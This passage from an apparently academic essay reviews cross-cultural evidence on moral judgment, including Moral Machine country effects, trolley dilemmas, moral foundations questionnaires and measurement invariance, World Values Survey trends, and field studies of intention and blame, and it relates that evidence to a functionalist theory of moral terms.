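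The project's public website makes this mistake even easier to make. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the site rescales each factor so that the weakest preference among 117 countries becomes 0.00 and the strongest becomes 1.00. On sparing the many, the United States scores 0.68, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The lowest country effects on this factor are around 0.4, so even in Japan players saved the larger group about 70% of the time. Reading Japan's score as an effect would wrongly suggest that the Japanese don't care how many people die.

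Awad and colleagues plot the unstandardised country effects in their supplement, and these effects show whether any preferences are reversed. The table gives their approximate ranges and also expresses each effect as the share of choices that went to the favoured side.

| Favoured side | Country effects, roughly | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
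| Young over elderly | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

On the first six factors, the effect has the same direction in every country. Reversals are possible only on the last three, where the effect is close to zero in some countries. Awad and colleagues write that participants favoured female characters in "nearly all countries", so a few countries are apparently exceptions. Participants across the three clusters therefore mostly share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them.

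This is less reassuring for the functionalist than it sounds, because countries that favour the same side on every factor can still disagree about cases in which the factors conflict. Imagine two countries near opposite ends of the ranges in the table, both favouring the young and the law-abiding. In the first, the effect of youth is 0.6 and the effect of crossing legally is 0.25. In the second, they are 0.4 and 0.45. The car must hit either a girl who is crossing against the light or an old man who is crossing legally. If the two effects simply add up, the girl's net advantage is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 in the first country, where about 68% of players save her. In the second it is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, and a narrow majority saves the man. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of voting methods, represents each country solely as a voter with its own list of weights.

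The strength of these preferences varies with other features of the countries. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order, the preference for saving more people correlates at 0.50 with individualism, a measure of how far a culture stresses the distinctive value of each person. The preference for high status correlates at 0.41 with economic inequality, and the preference for the lawful at 0.30 with the quality of a country's legal institutions. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who live where many break the rules and few are punished become more tolerant of jaywalkers. If so, part of the difference between countries may come from what people assume about jaywalking rather than from their basic principles. Crossing on red may not be the same act in Oslo as in Cairo, and players who see only a picture of a red signal have to assume the context.

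### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and the question is "What should the man in blue do?" *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 visitors had completed all three versions.

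In Switch, the man in blue can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because the boxcar stops when it hits the one person on that track. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. The death is a side effect of saving the five in Switch but the means of saving them in Footbridge, where the man also has to use his own physical force. Loop requires no such force, and people find it hard to decide whether the man intends the death or merely foresees it.

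Averaged over the countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In an earlier project covering 19 countries, participants preferred Switch to Loop by a statistically significant margin in only 11, and in two countries with very small samples the difference ran slightly in the other direction. In the 42-country study, the gap between Switch and Loop looked similar in every country with a large sample, which suggests that most of the apparent variation among the other countries was noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, so Awad and colleagues concluded that culture strongly influences responses to Footbridge.

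Countries can rank the dilemmas in the same order and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose that 85%, 78% and 62% of people in one country endorse the three sacrifices, against 70%, 58% and 35% in another. The order is the same, but only in the first country do most people endorse pushing the large person. In the actual data, participants in the United States were much more willing to endorse sacrifice than those in China and Japan, and Asian countries also differed widely among themselves. Endorsement in Footbridge averaged 51%, so differences of that size almost certainly put some countries above one half and others below it.

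The shared ordering gives the functionalist a common clause, roughly that it is worse to save five people by pushing someone to his death than by diverting a trolley onto him. But this clause only ranks the two acts. Both could be permissible, both could be wrong, or only pushing could be wrong. Applying the word "wrong" also requires a line between acts that are wrong and acts that are not, and communities that agree on the ranking can draw that line in different places.

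The average of 51% also suggests that participants in a typical country were split roughly in half, which national comparisons tend to obscure. The disagreement over Footbridge seems to be within most countries rather than between them. If a third of Japanese people accept the push, for example, "Japan rejects the push" would be a poor summary of Japanese folk morality.

### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues tested whether relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones, helps explain why people in some countries accept sacrifice more readily. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice in trolley problems and are less likely to choose them as partners. Losing others' trust does more harm where people depend on the same few friends and relatives for life, so Awad and colleagues expected fewer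 people to endorse sacrifice there.

The data fit this prediction. Across the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, it correlated with endorsing sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association survived controls for individualism, religiosity and national income. It came mostly from Asia, where the correlations in the same three dilemmas were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93. Judging by the width of the reported confidence intervals, these very high correlations rest on about six countries. The experiments on trust were also done in Western societies with high mobility, so the theory depends on the assumption that an opinion that reduces trust in a person there reduces it at least as much elsewhere.

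Even if the explanation is right, it leaves open whether social pressure stops people from admitting that they would sacrifice the one or makes the idea unthinkable to them. Awad and colleagues allow for both. In the first case, countries differ only in what people are prepared to say and may share the same folk morality, whereas in the second their moralities differ.

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to flip the switch or push the person, and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push, as in earlier studies. It made no difference in either group whether the people on the track would die or be injured and recover. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to act in the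 switch cases.

Both groups also rated the act's acceptability to other people higher than their own willingness to do it, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants paid more attention to what others would think. That is possible, but people who feared the majority's disapproval would more naturally expect few others to approve. The two scales are also hard to compare, since a person may find an act acceptable and still doubt that she could bring herself to do it.

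### Which trolley effects hold across regions

The 42-country study establishes an ordering but cannot explain it, because Footbridge differs from Switch in two ways: the death is a means, and the agent uses personal force. Experiments in the United States had separated these factors and found that personal force matters more when the agent intends the death as a means. *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reported a replication in 45 countries, which a large international team grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters.

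Personal force made people less accepting of the sacrifice in all three clusters, which is good evidence of a worldwide reluctance to kill with one's own hands. The interaction between personal force and intention replicated in the Western countries, but in the Eastern and Southern ones the evidence was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Whether people everywhere combine the two concerns in the same way is still unknown. The inconclusive results do not show that the regions differ or that intention matters less in the East.

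Bago and colleagues also found no strong association between these judgments and a country's individualism or collectivism. This is in slight tension with the Moral Machine, where individualism was among the better predictors of the preference for saving more people. The measures differ, since someone can prefer to save the larger group when somebody must die anyway without approving of killing one person to save five. But the contrast is a reason not to explain every national difference by a general opposition between an individualist West and a collectivist East. Awad and colleagues add that earlier researchers may have exaggerated the distance between East and West because they often compared the United States, which is near one extreme, with China or Japan, which are near the other.

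### Who took part

People who visit a viral website are an unrepresentative sample. Most players of the Moral Machine were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. Of the participants in the trolley study who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. These participants were also more progressive and much less religious than most populations.

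Awad and colleagues concede that their samples are not representative. They reply that nobody has collected moral preferences from representative samples in so many countries, and that their participants are at least more varied than the university students psychologists usually study. They also reweighted the US answers to the Moral Machine to match the census by age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians. This correction assumes that people who play the Moral Machine resemble others in the same demographic group, which may not hold, and the team did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

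The bias could affect the comparison of countries in either direction. Young graduates who spend their evenings on English-language websites in Lagos, Lima and Seoul may be more like one another than like their grandparents, in which case the data understate the differences between societies. On the other hand, small samples exaggerate differences. If 101 people each finish one session, they make about 202 decisions on the age dilemmas. With p near 0.745, the standard error of the effect is

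2 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202) ≈ 0.06

so the estimate could easily be off by 0.12 in either direction. The whole range of country effects for age is only about 0.2 wide, so a small country at the edge of that range may be there by luck.

A 2012 survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, cited by Awad and colleagues, provides better evidence than the website that Chinese people accept sacrifice less readily. It used random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. Chinese respondents endorsed sacrifice less than Americans and Russians did in all three trolley cases.

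### Forced choice and equal treatment

The Moral Machine makes people choose between a man and a woman even if they think the victim's sex should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this forced choice by asking roughly 2,350 American and British adults how self-driving cars should treat various groups. Some participants had only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women, much as on the Moral Machine, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Most people also wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. The clear exception was that most participants still wanted the car to save more people rather than fewer.

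Bigman and Gray also argue that if the website had forced players to choose between black and white pedestrians, the results would probably have shown a racial preference, but nobody would conclude that people want cars to discriminate by race.

The Moral Machine team replied that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been near zero. They also objected that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's main study mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally, though it could just as accurately have been described as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex, fitness and status, but support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points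 on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to save the law-abiding.

After a session, players could also set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equality for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. These answers match the weak and strong preferences in the original data, except on social status. Players had favoured executives over the homeless in their choices but set that slider to equality.

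The sliders started at positions estimated from the player's own choices rather than at the midpoint, which may have nudged people towards consistency. Even so, the designers' argument is stronger on age and lawfulness, while Bigman and Gray's is stronger on sex, fitness and status. A small average preference for women could mean that people think women's lives matter more, or that they think sex is irrelevant and use it to break a tie. A forced choice cannot distinguish between these two input clauses.

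The country effects for sparing people of higher status range from about 0.2 to 0.5, one of the wider spreads in the table. Yet many players rejected this preference when they saw a summary of their choices. If that happens in every country, brief reflection would shrink one of the larger differences between countries. However, the published slider results pool all countries, and Bigman and Gray studied only Americans and Britons, so we don't yet know whether people elsewhere prefer equal treatment to the same degree.

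### Unrealistic cases

Real drivers rarely know who will die, and no car can recognise an executive with certainty. Awad and colleagues admit that assuming such certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. It is a serious defect for someone who wants to design a car, but it matters less for the study of folk morality, where artificial cases are useful because they keep the facts fixed. The main worry there is that people have no settled opinion about such cases and form one on the spot. Bigman and Gray's results changed with the wording, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

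A related problem is that when people say what the car or the man in blue "should" do, they may mean that the act is obligatory, that it is permissible, or that they would do it themselves. Jiang and Harvey cite an earlier study in which 85% of people said that they would sacrifice the one but only about 65% considered it permissible. Some of the 81% who endorse flipping the switch may therefore think that it is wrong, so we cannot infer an input clause about wrongness directly from their answers.

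### What kinds of difference the experiments can detect

The trolley experiments are best at detecting differences in verdict. They find large disagreement over Footbridge, although much of it is between people in the same country. The Moral Machine is better suited to detecting differences in how much weight people give to each consideration, since it varies nine considerations at once and measures the effect of each. It finds that countries give different weights to considerations that nearly all of them recognise.

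Trolley cases are a poor guide to how much weight people give to different moral considerations. People may refuse to push one person to save several because they care a great deal about the rule against killing, because they care less about the number of deaths, or because they dislike intervening in anything. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a method for separating these three sources, called the CNI model after consequences, norms and inaction. Without a method like this, researchers cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether two countries with the same rate have it for the same reasons, or which of the three sources explains a difference between two rates.

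None of these experiments can show whether communities differ in how they connect moral notions, because none includes questions about those connections. The experimenters don't ask participants who say the man should push whether he would deserve blame for standing still, or whether he owes anything to the dead person's family. Communities could give identical answers to every trolley problem and still link obligation to blame in different ways.

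The experiments also cannot detect differences in moral vocabulary. The researchers chose the nine factors, and translators chose a word for "should" in each language. The characters have no names and no relation to the player. A player who thinks the first question is whether the man on the track is a kinsman, or whether pushing him would defile the household, cannot say so and must click on one of the two pictures.

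## Questionnaires on moral foundations and changing values

Loyalty to kin and fear of defilement, for which trolley cases leave no room, both have a place in moral foundations theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004. They suggested that human beings are born ready to react to a few kinds of conduct, and that each culture builds its own morality on these reactions, or foundations. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. (Researchers have since looked for the foundations inside language models as well.)

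Haidt, Jesse Graham and others later set five conditions for counting a concern as a foundation. People must raise the concern when they judge conduct that does not affect them, and they must react to violations quickly and emotionally. The concern must be widespread, though it need not be universal. There must also be evidence that people are predisposed to it before they are taught it, and a plausible account of how it evolved.

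*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that outsiders may find baffling. Among Brahmins in India, a son does wrong if he eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because the death has polluted him. According to the theory, an American who feels uneasy about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish is drawing on the same foundation, purity. A foundation is therefore much more general than an input clause, and the Brahmin and the American can share one without sharing a clause about haircuts.

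Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In one half, participants rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rate their agreement with judgments such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". A person's score on a foundation is the average of their answers to its items.

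Such scores seem well suited to testing whether two communities give the same considerations different weight, but before comparing Cairo with Dublin, researchers have to show that the scores mean the same thing in both places. The original research does not show this, because almost 95% of its participants lived in Western industrialised democracies, and all of them answered in English, on a website they had visited out of curiosity about their own morals.

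### When equal scores mean different things

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different populations. Suppose that people's average answer to a purity item depends on their concern about purity in this way:

average answer = intercept + loading × concern

The intercept is the answer people with no concern about purity would give. The loading is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of concern.

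The loading is 1 in both countries. The intercept is 1 in country A but 2 in country B, because people in B politely agree with whatever a researcher says. Both countries have an average answer of 3. In A, 3 = 1 + 1 × 2, so the concern is 2. In B, 3 = 2 + 1 × 1, so the concern is 1. People in A are therefore twice as concerned about purity as people in B, even though their average answers are the same.

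Different loadings cause a similar problem. If the intercept is 1 in both countries, the loading might still be 1 in A and 0.5 in B, perhaps because the translator chose an obscure word for "disgusting". An average answer of 2 in both countries would then correspond to a concern of 1 in A and 2 in B.

Researchers usually test for invariance in three steps:

1. Same structure. The same items go together everywhere. For example, the answers to the loyalty items rise and fall together, which suggests that a single underlying variable, or factor, lies behind them.
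2. Same loadings. A given difference in concern produces the same difference in answers everywhere. Researchers can then compare how strongly foundations correlate with one another or with anything else.
3. Same intercepts. People with the same concern give the same answers everywhere. Only at this point can researchers compare the averages of two countries.

Even the third step cannot detect a habit that affects all the items alike. If people in B add one point to every answer about purity, their answers look exactly as they would if people in B cared more about purity. The test can find an item that behaves differently from its neighbours, but here every item shifts by the same amount.

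### Do the five foundations hold up?

Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested the 20-item short form on students in 27 countries, which they divided into three sets of nine. The five-factor model failed in every country of the first set because at least two of the factors had an estimated correlation above 1. A real correlation can't be that high, and such an estimate usually means that the model contains more factors than people's answers can distinguish.

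They then let the items regroup, and only ten of the 20 loaded mainly on the factor the theory assigns them to. The regrouped model ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but in only two of the nine in the third. They tested invariance step by step in the six countries from the second set. On a common fit index, for which researchers want a value of at least 0.95, the model scored 0.87 when the structure had to be the same in every country, 0.82 when the loadings also had to match, and 0.62 when the intercepts did too.

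This result is weaker evidence against the universality of the foundations than it looks, because the model also failed in the United States and Germany, which were in the first set of countries. Moral differences in Kenya or Taiwan therefore don't explain the failure. The short form has only four items per foundation, and the students all answered them in the same order, which may have made neighbouring items look more alike than they are. However, two other questionnaires did better with the same students, and one of them had been developed through international collaboration from the start.

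In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz judged the short form more favourably. They used data from 30 societies, which they divided into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD groups. The five factors appeared in both groups, but the loadings differed.

The two results differ less than they appear to. Doğruyol and colleagues found the same structure but not the same loadings, so the questionnaire passes the first step but not the second. They also compared two large groups of societies, and a model can fit a group as a whole without fitting every society in it. Atari and colleagues make a related objection to the division, that societies differ from the United States by degrees. Neither study justifies comparing the average scores of two countries. Atari had earlier compared Iran with the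 United States on the original questionnaire, which failed all three steps.

### The revised questionnaire

Critics had complained that the fairness items ignored the difference between wanting equal shares and wanting people to get what they have earned. Atari and colleagues responded with a new questionnaire and a revised theory, which replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. An equality item states that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. A proportionality item reads "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". A person can want merit to count and still want less inequality, so the two foundations are not opposite ends of one scale.

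The team began with 116 candidate items and reduced them through successive trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They dropped the relevance format, which had made scores less consistent. Participants now rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. The main test included 3,902 people in 19 further countries, roughly 205 in each, with quotas to make the samples resemble the national populations. A final study, mostly of Americans, added Canada and brought the number of populations to 25. All participants answered online, so the samples contain no small-scale farming or herding communities.

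The final 36 items fitted six factors in all 19 countries better than the old items had fitted five. Two of the three usual indices of fit were within the recommended limits, but the third was 0.896, below the 0.95 that Iurino and Saucier had used as their standard. The loadings hardly differed between countries. For the intercepts, Atari and colleagues used a method that allows up to 25% of them to differ between countries. Care had the lowest share of differing intercepts, at 5.3%. Loyalty was just within the limit, at 24.6%, and purity exceeded it, at 39.5%. The worst purity item was about treating the human body like a temple.

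Tests by other teams matter because Haidt and Graham helped to create both the theory and the new questionnaire. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) tests the questionnaire in Turkey, which was not one of the original 25 countries, and relates it to moral behaviour. It also raises the question of whether the revised theory explains more than its rivals, such as the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The revised theory could explain less than a rival even if the questionnaire has six clearly distinct factors.

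Even with a good result on invariance, differences in average scores can be hard to interpret. Of the 19 countries, Egypt has the highest score on every foundation except authority, and Japan has the lowest on every foundation except purity. The Japanese may care less than anybody else about suffering, equality, merit, loyalty and authority. But it is at least as likely that they are less willing to say that a statement describes them "extremely well", a kind of habit the third step cannot detect.

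A rough remedy is to subtract each country's average over all six foundations. The table does this for care and purity in three countries.

| Country | Average of all six | Care | Purity | Care, relative | Purity, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 4.38 | 4.19 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Ireland | 3.33 | 4.01 | 2.51 | +0.68 | −0.82 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 3.03 | 2.63 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Egypt's raw purity score is 1.56 points higher than Japan's, but the two countries are only 0.11 apart when purity is scored relative to their other concerns. Egypt and Ireland are still 0.83 apart on the relative scores, because Egyptians rate purity about as highly as their other concerns and the Irish rate it far below theirs. This adjustment assumes that a habit of answering affects every statement equally, and purity is the foundation whose scores are hardest to compare, but a gap of 0.83 is large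 enough to allow for some error. Such a difference in weight can make "right" refer to different properties in two communities.

National averages also hide differences between religions. Muslims in the 19 countries averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Atari and colleagues separated differences between religions from differences between nations in a model of religiosity and the foundations, and found that religions differed much more than nations did. This fits Frank Jackson's definition of a moral community, which does not depend on national borders.

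### How the foundations hang together

Earlier work in the United States had found two clusters of moral concerns that were only weakly related. People who scored high on care tended to score high on fairness, and people who scored high on loyalty tended to score high on authority and purity. Atari and colleagues found a single cluster in 16 of their 19 countries. Only Ireland and New Zealand roughly matched the American pattern, with care and equality in one cluster and the other concerns in the second. In Peru, equality clustered with purity.

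The relation between equality and proportionality (reward according to merit) also varied by country. Their correlation was 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so people there who stressed one tended to stress the other. In Belgium it was −0.04, meaning the two were almost unrelated.

These correlations describe how people within a country differ from one another, whereas an internal role clause describes how a person reasons. The patterns therefore don't by themselves show that communities link their moral notions in different ways. If everyone in a village believes that disloyalty to the chief is also disobedience, the villagers link loyalty and authority closely. But if they all give the two values the same high scores, the correlation between them is undefined because nobody's score varies. The networks show that the American division between two clusters is found only among Americans and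 a few others, but they don't show whether an Emirati infers anything about equal shares from a premise about merit.

### What a shared structure leaves open

If future questionnaires passed all three steps in every country, people everywhere would vary along the same dimensions, but they could still hold very different positions on them. A libertarian and a communist can fit the same factor structure, because equality shows up as a factor only when people disagree about it.

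The procedure is also poorly suited to finding a common core of clauses that nearly everybody accepts, because answers to such statements have almost no variation for a factor to explain. When Atari and colleagues selected their items, they considered discarding those on which answers bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. This is sensible if the aim is to tell people apart, but for the functionalist it risks throwing away the best clauses.

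Another difficulty is that several of the care items describe the respondent's feelings, such as being pained when somebody ignores another person's needs. These items are relevant to the link between morality and motivation, but a person can have the feeling without believing that ignoring others' needs is wrong. The questionnaire also covers only the concerns that the researchers thought of. Atari and colleagues mention honour, liberty, honesty and ownership as possible further foundations, but nobody yet has a measure of these that works across cultures. A community whose most important moral notion is honour would therefore get six scores, none of which measures honour.

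Finally, people rate the foundations one at a time, so someone can give the top rating to both care and loyalty. Finding out which matters more to them requires a dilemma in which the two conflict. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) used nine such dilemmas in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. In one, respondents judge what is right when a person must either cause somebody pain or be disloyal to kin. Each society's average score measures how strongly people put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, and the averages range from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The scale passes the first step of the invariance test but not all three, so the exact distances between societies are uncertain.

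Most of the survey, which covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, is about everyday conduct. Participants rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as singing, arguing, kissing and eating, are in ten situations, including a funeral, a library and a job interview, which makes 150 combinations. Some participants also said whether someone who disapproved would mainly object that the behaviour is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate, or that it makes no sense.

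Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half and compared their answers about what the problem would be. The halves agreed almost completely, with correlations across the 150 combinations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. More or less everywhere, people consider kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate. Societies differ in how much weight they give these objections. The more individualistic ones are more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but comparatively harder on inconsiderate behaviour.

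This is unusually direct evidence that people can recognise the same considerations and weight them differently. The differences are also fairly small compared with the agreement on which acts are worse than others. But at least half of the participants were students, and many of the norms concern etiquette, which may lie outside folk morality. Agreement about eating on buses, for example, would not settle what "wrong" refers to.

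### Are values converging?

All these questionnaires measure moral views at one time or a few times, while Frank Jackson's assumption of convergence is about how those views will change. The World Values Survey is better suited to testing it because it has included some of the same questions since 1981, though with a different sample of people from each country each time. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used answers from 406,185 people to 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds to find out whether values in 76 countries were becoming more alike.

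Their main measure is the standard deviation of the country averages for each question in each round, with answers put on a scale from 0 to 1. If it grows, countries are moving apart on that question. It grew on 27 of the 40 questions. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. The other four questions with the sharpest divergence were on divorce, suicide, abortion and whether children should learn obedience. Answers to six of these seven questions are verdicts on a kind of act, and input clauses consist of such verdicts.

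The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the survey's first round there to 18% in the most recent. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

Other pairs of countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average answer on homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. It is hard to tell from such figures whether Hong Kong will settle at a different level of tolerance or reach the same level later. The scale stops at 1, so Canada's average must eventually rise more slowly, and Hong Kong's could then catch up.

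The divergence in values may be slowing. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. Countries near each other also became more alike in their values, even as high-income Western countries diverged from the rest of the world.

Variation in which countries took part in each round does not seem to explain the result, which also appeared among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds. Differences in how people use a scale matter less here than in a single survey, because each country is compared with its own past. If Pakistanis always answer half a point lower than Australians with the same opinion, the half point cancels out. A change in that habit, or in the meaning of a word such as "justifiable", would still distort the comparison.

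Eriksson and colleagues also compared their respondents' answers with a survey from 2000 to 2003 that had used many of the same questions. They found that norms around the world had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies for which they give figures, and listening to music on headphones in all but one. Arguing and flirting had each become less acceptable in most of them.

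These results are compatible with the divergence in the World Values Survey. If every society becomes more relaxed about crying by the same amount, the societies remain as far apart as before. The change also doesn't follow a simple path from Ethiopia's norms towards Sweden's. Individualistic societies are more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, so Eriksson and colleagues predicted that it would become more acceptable over time, but the worst of it became less acceptable.

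### Change is not the same as reflection

Forty years of change is relevant to Frank Jackson's assumption only if reflection caused some of it. The surveys don't show why anyone changed their mind, or even whether anyone did. Each round of the World Values Survey questions new people, so a country's average can shift because older citizens die and younger ones with different opinions replace them.

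Several likely causes of changing values have little to do with argument. Countries that are near each other, or that have similar wealth or religions, tend to have similar values. Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected opinion there. Hardly anyone needed to reconsider a principle to get used to headphones.

An optimist could reply that the West has had decades of public argument about divorce and homosexuality, and that other countries will reach the same conclusions when they have had as much. A pessimist could point out that people in Pakistan argue about these things too. Deciding between them would require following the same people in several countries through a long, well-informed debate to see whether the national averages moved closer together. Countries' values have grown further apart even though the countries have more contact with one another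 than ever before. This counts against the idea that exposure to other people's opinions is enough to produce agreement, but Jackson asks for much more than exposure.

The trend could still matter to him indirectly. The procedure he has in mind starts from the judgments people now hold and adjusts them until they fit together. If the result depends on the starting judgments, countries that are drifting apart are becoming less likely to converge on reflection. Otherwise, the drift doesn't affect his assumption.

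## Field experiments and ethnographic records

People who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming hardly appear in the online experiments and questionnaires. Some anthropologists have studied their moral views through field experiments, mainly to find out how much a wrongdoer's intentions matter. Others have spent a year or more in one place and recorded what people there praise and condemn. Unlike trolley cases, the field experiments cover how judging an act to be bad connects with judgments about punishment and excuses.

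### Intention and blame in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented the same short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Sumatra, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

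In the stories, a man hits another person, poisons a village well, takes someone else's bag, or breaks a food taboo. Some participants heard that he did it on purpose and others that it was an accident (say, he tripped or mistook the bag for his own). Two other versions left out his intention and gave him a motive for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of him. Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did, so Barrett and colleagues combined the two into a single contrast between high and low intent.

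Across all the societies and stories, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about 5. If half the people who hear about an accident call it bad or very bad (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would say the same of the deliberate act (odds of 5 to 1). The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which could be due to chance.

Intent had its largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no statistically significant effect overall on Yasawa or among the Himba. These two groups and the Hadza made little or no distinction between poisoning a well by accident and doing it on purpose, although participants in general considered the poisoning the most harmful of the four acts. Each society had only about 32 participants, and each participant heard one version of each story, so testing the effect of intent on a single act in one society means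 comparing about 16 people with 16 others. A modest effect could go undetected in a sample that small.

A second set of stories concerned excuses for hitting someone. In every society, people judged the act much less harshly if the man was defending himself or had to get past somebody to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Societies differed over whether to excuse a man with a history of mental illness or a man who wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight. People in Los Angeles were considerably more lenient toward both, while people on Yasawa made no allowance for either. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting weak people is praiseworthy because it toughens them. Barrett and colleagues take this as a hint that a weak form of moral objectivism may be universal, though people can hold a man to local rules without thinking they apply everywhere.

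The Yasawan pattern may exist because several Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons. Without such speculation, a bystander can see an attacker or a fire, but not a mistaken belief. This explanation is incomplete, since a bystander can also see some accidents, such as a man tripping.

In 2019, Rita McNamara and colleagues tested whether a norm against speculating about other people's thoughts affects moral judgment. They compared Yasawans, who have this norm, with Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans, who don't. The Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, giving more weight to outcomes than the other two groups did. But when the researchers first got Yasawans to think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Since a short exercise reversed the pattern, Yasawans evidently have the idea that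 intentions matter, and differ from the other groups partly in when they think it proper to apply it.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on fieldwork in Madagascar to describe how people respond to incest. People there expect a catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, expect innocent people to suffer for it, and hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. Yet the same people take intention into account when they discuss other wrongs, and understand its relevance even to incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that they are considering both blame and a separate, more troubling question about society. Similarly, a villager who gives the worst rating to someone who accidentally poisoned a well might be thinking about the harm to the water supply as well as the person's blame.

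Western societies also sometimes ignore intention. Barrett and colleagues mention speeding, for which a driver is liable even if he didn't know his speed. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some conduct only by what they can observe.

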